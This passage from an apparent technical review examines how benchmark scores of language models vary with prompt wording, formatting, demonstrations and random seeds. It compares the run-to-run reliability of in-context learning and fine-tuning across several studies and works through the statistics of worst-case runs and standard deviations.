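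The same audit measured the spread for ten models on film reviews, over four prompts that did not ask for reasoning. The spread ran from 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B to 91.6 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The larger figure is hard to interpret because Karmakar and Chatterjee did not rescore these answers. It means that the model scored at most 8.4% with its worst prompt on a two-way task. If its answers were readable, it would have had to reverse nearly every label to score that low. More likely, the model, which tends to reason at length, had not reached an answer within its 32-token limit.

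Excluding the DeepSeek model, Mistral-7B had the largest spread on film reviews, at 50 points. This spread wasn't purely an effect of wording, because one of the four prompts added three labelled examples and another left out the instruction. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic, all ten models had spreads of at least 23 points.

Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the prompt. The correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five benchmarks, and with only ten models, none of these values was statistically distinguishable from zero. All ten had fewer than 8 billion weights, so these results are not evidence about much larger models.

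### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reach a less reassuring conclusion than Hua and colleagues. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that average accuracy fell by up to about 21 points. They also conclude that the leading commercial models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, have much the same weakness as smaller open ones.

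The size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of change. The table shows the drop in percentage points from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks, for prompts with no demonstrations.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
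| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around it | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The 21-point drop comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. Its accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when five quotation marks were added to each end of the prompt. With demonstrations in the prompt, the same change lowered its accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, roughly half of what guessing would give. The model had to put its chosen letter inside a special tag, and the scorer read only that tag, so many of the lost points probably come from answers the scorer couldn't read.

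The main results don't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones. A further test of Claude Opus 4.5 leaves out questions where the scorer found no answer. In that test, three kinds of damage to the words lowered scores by 2.8 points on average, compared with about 5.1 points in the main results. The two figures weight the benchmarks differently, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure the effect of unreadable answers. Asking the model to reason first reduced the drop only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

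GPT-5's score fell by a similar amount, 3.5 to 5.7 points, after each of ten very different changes to the questions, from paraphrases to spaces around punctuation. Sensitivity to wording would more likely produce large drops for some changes and small ones for others. The single run on the unaltered questions may have differed in some other way, such as how many answers the scorer could read. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so these results may not reflect how it performs with more.

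Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. A model judge found that only five of 2,400 altered questions failed this test, and three human experts largely agreed with it on a smaller sample. But a question can pass and still be much harder to read. The default typo setting gives each word and each character a 50% chance of alteration, so a drop of six or nine points with typos this heavy is a different finding from a drop caused by a small punctuation change, such as a colon.

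Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 37.2% to 0.9% under word-level changes to the prompt. The model often copied split words from the prompt into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the program no longer ran.

Adding demonstrations did not consistently reduce the loss from quotation marks. The loss rose from 16.5 to 27.3 points for Qwen3-8B but fell from 6.7 to 4.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B.

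### What "half of the variance" means

*Brittlebench* also divides the variation in a model's answers into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. Let $p_i$ be the share of prompt versions under which the model answers question $i$ correctly, with $m$ questions in total. If every question appears in every version, the variance of the individual results, each scored 1 or 0, is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{questions}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompts}},$$

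where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_i$. The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large when it gets the same question right under some prompts and wrong under others. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

The brittleness score was around one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the two commercial models. The score can be high even when accuracy doesn't vary between prompts. In the earlier example of four questions and three prompts, three questions had $p_i = 2/3$ and one had $p_i = 1$. The question part is 0.021 and the prompt part is 0.167, so the brittleness score is 89% even though every prompt scored exactly 75%.

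A high brittleness score is therefore compatible with the stable averages that Hua and colleagues found. Both studies also found unstable answers on GPQA, and in *Brittlebench* prompts accounted for more than half of the variance on that benchmark. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the brittleness score includes any random variation between identical runs. The score would also rise with a harsher set of changes to the prompts.

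### Large models and small ones under the same changes

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. It used the same kinds of layout change as Sclar and colleagues, with two fixed demonstrations in every prompt, so the meaning stayed the same. The main experiments covered 52 tasks and eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion weights. The paper also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks.

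| Model | Accuracy | Average spread over formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B but had about a sixth of its spread, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference in spread. On some individual tasks, the two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

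Unreadable answers may account for part of the gap, because the scoring method made a large difference in the small models. Gemma 2 9B's standard deviation over formats was about 16 points when it wrote its answer and the scorer required an exact match, but about 1.5 points when the scorer compared the probabilities of the options. All eight small models varied less across formats with the second method.

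Hua and colleagues found the opposite problem, that comparing probabilities gave unstable results. The demonstrations probably explain the difference, because Seleznyov and colleagues' prompts showed the model where the answer belonged, while some of Hua and colleagues' templates asked for a sentence before the chosen letter.

Seleznyov and colleagues also compared ways of making models less sensitive to layout:

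- **Batch calibration** averages the log-probability of each label over many test questions and subtracts that average from the label's score on each question. It significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all eight. It works less well when one label is much more common than the others, because it pushes the model towards predicting all labels equally often.
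- **Averaging over formats** asks each question in several formats and averages the label probabilities. This reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could pull down the average.
- **LoRA training on varied formats** raised accuracy considerably, but reduced the spread for only one model and increased it for another.

Taking a majority vote over several prompt formats reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. This method doesn't need access to probabilities, but it requires several model calls per question.

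Apart from the judges, the newest commercial models in these studies are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. The results don't show how models released in the second half of 2026 respond to the same changes. The largest spreads come from models that were released in 2023 or have fewer than 15 billion parameters.

### When a new prompt changes the ranking

Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of format can change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 examples, so a small test set doesn't explain most of them.

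In *Brittlebench*, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the ranking most, while spaces around punctuation barely affected it.

Better scoring makes model rankings vary less between templates, but doesn't always make them stable. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under each template and calculated the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order every time. Using the judge raised this average from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

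*Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares seven models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Qwen2.5-7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth across nine set-ups. Three of the set-ups used different demonstrations, three used different option labels and three used different task descriptions, so wording and layout were only part of the cause. The HellaSwag tests also used only 100 questions, so one changed answer moves a score by a full point, which can be enough to reorder models that are close together.

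Li, Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with eight sets of demonstrations on three benchmarks. For each model on each benchmark, accuracy with the best and worst sets differed by 7 to 12 points. Li, Wu and colleagues report that all six differences were statistically significant, but they chose which two sets to compare after seeing the scores, as Dodge and colleagues did with their seeds. With pairs chosen this way, chance alone could easily produce the four p-values between 0.014 and 0.047. The other two p-values were below 0.001 and are stronger evidence that the choice of demonstrations affected accuracy.

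They address this by drawing a new set-up at random for each question, so that no model benefits on every question from a format that happens to suit it. They report that this gives equally stable averages with less than half the computation. Like Brown and colleagues' use of new demonstrations for each question, this method measures average performance over many prompts, not accuracy with one fixed prompt.

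## Do in-context learning and fine-tuning fail in different ways?

In-context learning and fine-tuning fail in partly different ways. With few labels, both methods have runs that fail, and studies disagree about which method's accuracy depends more on which examples are drawn. The two methods differ more clearly in how they fail. In-context learning tends to do badly when the task uses a language or symbols that the model barely knows. Fine-tuning can turn from good to bad within a single training run, and it can damage abilities unrelated to the task.

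In-context learning and fine-tuning are hard to compare fairly because researchers often prompt a model with billions of weights and fine-tune one with a few hundred million. If the smaller model fails more often, its size may be the cause. Ghosh and colleagues found that several earlier comparisons favouring fine-tuning had used different model sizes or numbers of examples for the two methods, while some favouring in-context learning had fine-tuned for only one to five passes over the data.

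### The same models with sixteen examples

Mosbach and colleagues designed their 2023 comparison of in-context learning and fine-tuning so that differences in model size would not confound it. They applied both methods to the same seven models from Meta's open OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Each method got sixteen labelled examples, drawn at random ten times, and the model's answer was whichever of "Yes" and "No" it gave the higher probability. They also tried three prompt patterns. Two of the tasks, MNLI and RTE, ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the third, QQP, asks whether two questions are duplicates.

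With in-context learning, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 71.4% on MNLI (best run 74.9%) and 61.7% on RTE (best run 66.8%). Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at every model size. On QQP, most models did worse than the majority classifier under either method, and only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat it.

The text gives averages and maxima but no minima, although scatter plots show the individual runs. An average and a maximum don't determine how low the worst run scored. All ten MNLI runs could lie close to 71%, or nine could score 74.9% and the tenth 39.9%, which is worse than guessing. Both cases have the same mean and could have almost the same maximum.

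A second test, on the HANS challenge set, revealed failures that don't show up in ordinary accuracy. HANS tests whether models treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", though it uses only words from that sentence. When Mosbach and colleagues gave the models MNLI demonstrations and tested them on HANS, only the largest model did well, and only in four of its ten runs.

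The other six runs can't have done badly on MNLI itself. If the published average and maximum describe the same ten runs, their accuracies fall below the best run's by a total of 35 points. Even if the six runs accounted for all 35 points, they would still average 69%. A developer who checked only ordinary test questions could have accepted any of them.

Fine-tuning looked better than in-context learning on HANS, but the result depends on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) the researchers kept. In the main plots, Mosbach and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest HANS accuracy, and most runs of the three largest models then did at least as well on HANS as on MNLI. When they chose checkpoints by ordinary accuracy instead, fine-tuning's lead disappeared at the largest size. The table shows fine-tuning's average HANS accuracy minus in-context learning's, in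 percentage points, with checkpoints chosen by ordinary accuracy.

| Size of model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning beats in-context learning at 30 billion weights on both the ordinary task and the challenge set, but the last row doesn't support the claim about the challenge set. Fine-tuning's advantage at 6.7 and 13 billion is more convincing, and a second model family, Pythia, shows something similar. With RTE examples, fine-tuning led on HANS by 8 points at 6.9 billion weights and by 6 points at 12 billion, but the methods tied at 2.8 billion.

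Checkpoints matter this much because HANS accuracy changed sharply during some fine-tuning runs, in a few of them after about 75 training steps. The same examples and seed can therefore give a good or bad model, depending on when training stops. In-context learning has no training steps, so it can't fail in this way.

### How many labels does fine-tuning need to be reliably ahead?

A developer who can collect more labels may want to know how many would make fine-tuning the better choice. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, looked for this number on eight datasets. They fine-tuned the small "base" versions of BERT and RoBERTa on anywhere from ten examples to the full training set. For in-context learning, they used six larger or more general models, including Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. They ran fine-tuning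 100 times per experiment and the other approaches 20 times, or ten for GPT-4o-mini. Each new seed changed all the random factors at once, including the data split, the labelled examples, the starting weights and the demonstrations.

They define two break-even points. Let $\bar{F}$ and $s_F$ be the mean and standard deviation for fine-tuning, and $\bar{I}$ and $s_I$ those for in-context learning. At the mean break-even, fine-tuning becomes better on average:

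$$\bar{F} > \bar{I}.$$

At the strict break-even, it stays ahead after the researchers subtract one standard deviation from its mean and add one to its rival's:

$$\bar{F} - s_F > \bar{I} + s_I.$$

The table shows how many labels fine-tuning needed to reach each point. Scores are macro F1, and "never" means even the full training set was not enough. The two columns on the right compare fine-tuning with prompts that contain no demonstrations.

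| Dataset | In-context learning: mean | In-context learning: strict | No demonstrations: mean | No demonstrations: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 9,000 | 20,000 | 350 | 900 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 375 | 700 | 350 | 500 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 500 | never | 350 | 700 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 5,000 | never | 4,250 | 6,000 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 300 | 800 | 40 | 60 |
| TREC (6 question types) | 250 | 600 | 30 | 50 |
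| SNIPS (7 user requests) | 50 | never | 30 | 40 |
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 50 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Pecher and colleagues report that fine-tuning needs 100 labels on average to match in-context learning, a figure that seems to cover all their models, including weak ones. The median is about 340 labels when fine-tuning is compared with the best in-context model on each dataset. With sixteen labels, in-context learning did better on average than fine-tuning on all eight datasets.

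This seems to contradict the OPT results, where the two methods did about equally well with sixteen examples. The choice of models probably explains the difference. Mosbach and colleagues applied both methods to the same model, while Pecher and colleagues mostly compared small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones, and picked the best model for each approach after seeing the scores. Their table helps a developer choose between tools, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

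The number of classes also affects how many labels fine-tuning needs to overtake in-context learning. It needed 50 to 300 on the four datasets with more than two classes, and 375 to 9,000 on the two-class tasks. Some of the larger models' original training data may also have included these datasets, which would raise their scores and the number of labels needed.

The strict break-even demands much more than a significant difference in means. Suppose both methods have standard deviation $s$, with 100 runs of one and 20 of the other. The standard error of the difference is

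$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.24s,$$

so a gap of about half a standard deviation would be significant at the usual 95% level. The strict rule requires a gap of two standard deviations, about four times as large.

That makes it more useful to a developer who will run each method only once. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the runs are independent, the probability that a random fine-tuning run beats a random in-context run at the strict break-even is

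$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_F+s_I}{\sqrt{s_F^2+s_I^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its mean. The result is 92% if the two standard deviations are equal and 84% if one of them is zero. At the mean break-even it is only 50%.

Pecher and colleagues call the strict point the "worst-case size", but a method can pass this test and still have runs with very low accuracy. In the ten-run table, method A fails because it leads B by two points and would need to lead by 12.2. Suppose instead that A scored 52% in only one run out of 200 and otherwise scored as it did in the other nine runs. Its mean would be 85.2% and its standard deviation about 2.8 points, so its lower figure would be 82.3%. That is above B's upper figure of 81.6%, so A would pass, even though one developer in 200 would get a classifier little better than chance.

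A method can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to bad runs. On SNIPS, fine-tuning was ahead on average with 50 labels but never reached the strict point, even with about 15,000. The lead may have been too small, since Llama-3 did about as well with in-context learning as the fine-tuned models did. When two methods both score near 100%, neither has room to lead by the sum of their standard deviations.

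Standard deviations have one advantage over minima in this study. Fine-tuning had at least five times as many runs as in-context learning, which would have biased a comparison of minima against fine-tuning.

### Which method depends more on the draw of examples?

In the same study, in-context learning varied most from run to run, mostly because of the random choice of examples. Prompts without demonstrations varied least. Fine-tuning also varied a lot with few labels, but with more than about 60% of a dataset, it varied less than prompts without demonstrations. A small standard deviation for fine-tuning may therefore be due to training on thousands of labels rather than to a more stable method.

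*BUFFET* (Asai, Kudugunta et al., 2024) compares in-context learning and fine-tuning on 15 datasets covering 54 languages. For each dataset and language, every method must use the same three small sets of training examples. On Amazon product reviews, the standard deviation across the three sets was 2.2 points for in-context learning with BLOOM (7 billion parameters) and 0.2 for a fine-tuned mT5-base (580 million). Asai and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is even more sensitive to the choice of examples than few-shot fine-tuning.

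But mT5 had already trained on a full English dataset for the same task before it saw any of the three sets. Across the benchmark's sentiment tasks, it scored 89.8% with the English training alone and 91.0% after the extra examples. Since the extra examples added only about one point on average, swapping one set for another is unlikely to change the score much. A version of mT5 without the English training scored 67.2%, and its standard deviation would better indicate how much scores vary when a developer has only sixteen reviews.

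By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning varied about three times as much as in-context learning on English film reviews. Their fine-tuned model had no earlier training on the task. The two results suggest that what the model learned before the examples were drawn matters at least as much as whether its weights change.

A small spread can also mean that a method fails every time. In BUFFET, a 13-billion-parameter version of mT5 using in-context learning averaged 50.0% on the two-way sentiment tasks, the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that gave every review the same label would score 50% on a balanced test set regardless of the examples in its prompt, with a standard deviation of zero.

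Demonstrations can lower a model's accuracy. On tasks of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the instruction-trained model mT0 scored 48.5% without demonstrations and 32.6% with four. These tasks have three possible answers, so the lower score is about what guessing would give. Asai and colleagues suggest that mT0 adapted too closely to its training format, which was instructions without examples. A developer could keep drawing new demonstrations without fixing this problem, because mT0 handles demonstrations badly in general.

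Good sets of examples did not carry over reliably between models either. BLOOM and its instruction-trained version, BLOOMZ, did best with different sets in 49.7% of cases, compared with the roughly 67% expected by chance when there are three sets to choose from.

A cleaner design would use one model and the same draws for both methods. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, do this with five random sets of demonstrations on most of their benchmarks. Besides in-context learning, they test a form of LoRA training that holds out one demonstration, puts the others into the prompt in random order, and trains the model to answer the held-out one. At test time the prompt contains all the demonstrations. The examples therefore affect the method through both the weights and the prompt, and a poor draw could hurt it through either. But training on shuffled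 prompts might make the model less sensitive to order.

### Languages and symbols the model barely knows

Ghosh and colleagues invented languages so that the models could not have trained on the task before. They wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols, gave 18 open models sample strings from each language, and tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to correct strings than to strings with one error. The score is the chance that a random correct string gets a higher probability than a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. They tested fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same models and strings, with three random draws, and kept the best number of passes for fine-tuning and of repetitions for in-context learning.

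Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. Scores for in-context learning varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Newer models were not always better, since Llama-2-7B ranked among the good in-context learners and Llama-3.1-8B among the poor ones.

The choice of symbols also affected the results. The researchers kept the grammar the same but replaced the digits with Latin letters, then with tokens that rarely appear in training text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the only model tested this way, performance varied more with the symbols under in-context learning than under fine-tuning, and in-context learning did worst with the rare tokens. A prompt can therefore fail because of the symbols it uses, even when the pattern to learn is the same.

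These results concern differences between models and symbols. They don't show that in-context learning varies more when a developer keeps the same model and redraws the examples, which is the variation shown in the ten-run table.

The same experiments also give some evidence on whether the same test items are hard under both methods. Ghosh and colleagues measured how hard each string was for the model under each method. The two sets of measurements were positively correlated, but the correlation was below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The same strings were therefore often hard under both methods when there were few examples, but this overlap tended to shrink as examples were added.

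Results in real languages also depend on what a model already knows. *Analyzing and Adapting Large Language Models for Few-Shot Multilingual NLU* (Razumovskaia, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) tested both methods on five language tasks with training sets of 30 to 1,000 examples. Each set had the same content in every language. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for one task, identifying what a customer wants from a bank or hotel.

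| Model and method | Amharic | Marathi | Turkish | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, trained classifier | 30.0 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.5 |
| Flan-T5-base, fine-tuned | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.3 | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, in-context learning | 26.6 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 61.7 | 66.6 |

LaBSE is a sentence encoder for about 100 languages, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of it. Its scores differ by just three points between languages. Llama-3.1, which was prompted, does far better in most languages but drops by 40 points between English and Amharic. The models' original training data explains these gaps better than the choice between training and prompting does. Flan-T5-base is also fine-tuned, but it learned mostly from English text and has the largest gap, 51 points.

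Razumovskaia and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on as few as 30 examples matched or beat the three open models in their main in-context comparison, and overtook GPT-3.5 with 50 or 100. They acknowledge that the two methods used different models. The methods also used different numbers of examples, because fewer than 30 fitted into the open models' prompts, while fine-tuning could use up to 1,000. The main tables give one score per setting, so they can't show how often a particular draw of examples failed.

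With in-context learning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.0 on every task, including one with only three possible answers, where guessing would be right a third of the time. This is probably because the scorer couldn't parse the answers. Newer models also mostly failed to follow the required output format on a task that involves picking details out of a customer's message. A classifier with fixed outputs can't fail this way because it always gives one of the allowed labels.

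### Damage to abilities outside the task

A fine-tuned model can score well on its task and fail at others. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025) compares full fine-tuning, LoRA and in-context learning on 13 benchmarks, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with 64 or 128 examples per method. It also tests how well the model can still answer Natural Questions, a set of real questions from Google users, while it learns a new task.

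In one experiment, full fine-tuning on 64 examples quickly taught a model to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, but the model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell to zero. When given instructions for other tasks, it labeled the words of the instructions instead of following them. LoRA taught the model the same task with the same 64 examples, and accuracy on Natural Questions remained stable. In-context learning did not change the model's weights, so it could not cause this kind of damage.

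LoRA gave only limited protection, as accuracy on Natural Questions fell below 20% with 512 examples. With sixteen examples, LoRA failed to learn the word-labelling task, while full fine-tuning did fairly well. Mosbach and colleagues, by contrast, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning performed similarly with sixteen RTE examples. RTE may require less learning because the model chooses between "Yes" and "No" rather than among 17 word classes. Bohnet and colleagues also used standard settings, so a different step size might have helped LoRA.

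Which method had the highest accuracy depended on the task:

- On two planning tasks, both forms of fine-tuning did much better than in-context learning.
- On four word-labelling tasks, in-context learning was best with 64 examples, but the others had nearly caught up at 128.
- On questions that mainly test knowledge, more examples made little difference.

Full fine-tuning also had trouble with a harder grammar task, identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because it reached 100% even with few examples, while test accuracy was near zero with sixteen examples and only about 20% with 1,024.

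Bohnet and colleagues show a single fine-tuning run that they consider representative, rather than an average, because averaging can blur the moment when the model starts to forget. This makes the forgetting easy to see, but it can't show how often forgetting happens or how much its severity varies across runs.

Whether the damage matters depends on the product. Losing the ability to answer questions doesn't matter if the developer's model only sorts film reviews. But if the model also replies to customers, a run with excellent accuracy on reviews could still be the worst one, and the lowest review score across runs wouldn't reveal that.

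### One low score in three LoRA runs

Fine-tuned models that write out their answers can also fail in ways that resemble failed prompts. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks comparing training data and recipes before they repeated one set-up with three seeds. That set-up used LoRA on a Qwen model with about 36 billion weights, and the runs differed only in the starting values of LoRA's matrix $A$ and the order of the data.

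| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The overall scores of the three runs span 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had previously measured. The runs invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

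Most of the drop with seed 43 comes from logic. The overall score averages mathematics, common sense and logic. If the three count equally, the fall in logic from 56.2 to 35.6 accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between seeds 42 and 43. With seed 43, the model also left out the requested answer line far more often, which makes answers harder to score correctly.

The logic questions have three possible answers: true, false and unknown. In one case, changing the training seed cut a model's accuracy on "true" questions from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model began to answer "unknown" instead. Results on the other two classes stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues found a similar lean towards one label in GPT-3, caused by the order and balance of the demonstrations in the prompt. The two failures can look the same in a model's answers, even though the first came from a random difference in training.

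The training set had 59,107 examples, so this was not few-shot fine-tuning, and the study did not compare it with in-context learning. It does show that LoRA results can vary between runs even with plenty of data. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but this estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the low score as a failure that happens in roughly one run in three, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%.

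Other properties hardly changed between seeds. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. A run can therefore fail on accuracy even when the model learns what the training was meant to teach.

### Which patterns recur?

How far each comparison isolates the method depends on what the researchers kept equal.

| Study | Same model for both methods | Labelled examples | Runs per method |
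|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | Yes | 16 for each method | 10 draws |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Yes | Same strings | 3 draws |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Same demonstrations | 5 draws on most benchmarks |
| Bohnet and colleagues | Yes | 64 or 128 for each method | Fine-tuning curves show one run |
| Pecher and colleagues | Mostly no | Same pool, but prompts hold fewer | 100 for fine-tuning, 20 or 10 for in-context learning |
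| Asai and colleagues | No | Same sets, plus English data for the main fine-tuned model | 3 sets |
| Razumovskaia and colleagues | No | Under 30 in prompts, 30 to 1,000 for fine-tuning | One score per setting in the main tables |

In natural-language classification, the best-supported pattern is that fine-tuning varies less between runs as labeled examples are added. Pecher and colleagues found this across their datasets, and it is consistent with the very small variation that Dodge and colleagues found with 67,000 film reviews. The Greek study gives reason to doubt that the pattern extends to models that write long answers. In-context learning benefits less from extra labeled examples, because a prompt holds a limited number of demonstrations and accuracy sometimes falls before the prompt is full.

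In the invented languages, in-context learning also depended more than fine-tuning on the choice of model. The multilingual results suggest that fine-tuning depends on this choice too when the underlying model knows little of the language. The methods do differ in forgetting, which only fine-tuning can cause because it changes the model's weights.

Neither in-context learning nor fine-tuning consistently has higher average accuracy. With the same OPT model and sixteen examples, they scored similarly on ordinary test questions. Large prompted models beat small fine-tuned ones when labels were scarce, and the small models needed between 50 and 9,000 labels to overtake them. Fine-tuning did better on planning, while in-context learning did better on word labelling with 64 examples.

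The evidence is weakest on whether in-context learning or fine-tuning has more failed runs when both use the same model and the same draws, which is the question that matters most to the developer with sixteen reviews. Mosbach and colleagues come closest to answering it, and they rate the variance of both methods as high. The failed run in the ten-run table came from in-context learning, but based on these studies, it could just as plausibly have come from fine-tuning.

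## How many runs do a worst case and a standard deviation need?

Estimating worst-case accuracy and standard deviation reliably takes more runs than most few-shot studies use. Comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning often use three to ten runs per method. With ten runs, there is a 35% chance of missing a failure that happens one time in ten, and a standard deviation estimated from five runs can be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

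### A minimum depends on the number of runs

For normally distributed scores, a short calculation shows how fast the minimum tends to fall as runs are added. The highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution lies below $x$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$. The density of the highest draw is therefore $n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. The curve is symmetric, so the lowest draw lies on average as far below the mean as the highest lies above it. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is

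$$\mathbb{E}[A_{(1)}] = \mu - \sigma d_n, \qquad d_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx.$$

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for any rank, and a University of Washington table lists the results for samples of 2 to 14.

| Runs | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | Expected minimum for a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 4 points |
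|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 76.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 72.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70.0 |

The method is the same throughout the last column, but its expected minimum is about five points lower with 100 runs than with five. The expected gap between the best and worst runs also grows, from 2.3 standard deviations with five runs to 5.0 with 100.

Minima from different numbers of runs are not comparable, whether or not the scores are normally distributed. Suppose two teams test the same method, one with five runs and the other with 20. Each of the 25 runs is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the team with 20 runs has an 80% chance of reporting the lower minimum (ignoring ties).

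If one method has $n$ runs and its rival only $k$, a researcher can put them on the same footing by averaging the minimum over every possible subset of $k$ runs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,A_{(i)}.$$

In the ten-run table, method A's minimum accuracy is 52% over all ten runs but averages 67.7% over subsets of five. Half of these subsets leave out run 9, which scored 52%, and their minima are all 83% or more. Method B's minimum averages 77.8% over subsets of five, close to its ten-run minimum of 77%.

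The minimum is also a rough lower bound for the next run. The next run falls below the lowest of $n$ earlier runs with probability $1/(n+1)$, again ignoring ties. That probability is 17% after five runs and 9% after ten.

### The chance of missing a failure

If a run fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that none of $n$ runs fails is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To see at least one failure with 95% probability, a researcher needs $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, which means

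$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For rare failures this is roughly $3/p$.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

These figures are optimistic if the draws overlap, as ten sets of sixteen reviews from a pool of only 40 would.

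The ten-run table can't show that A fails more often than B. If both had the same failure rate and exactly one of the 20 runs failed, that run would be as likely to belong to B as to A. A confidence interval for each failure rate makes the same point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for a share estimated from few observations. They had test questions in mind, but the formula works for runs as well. With an observed share $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

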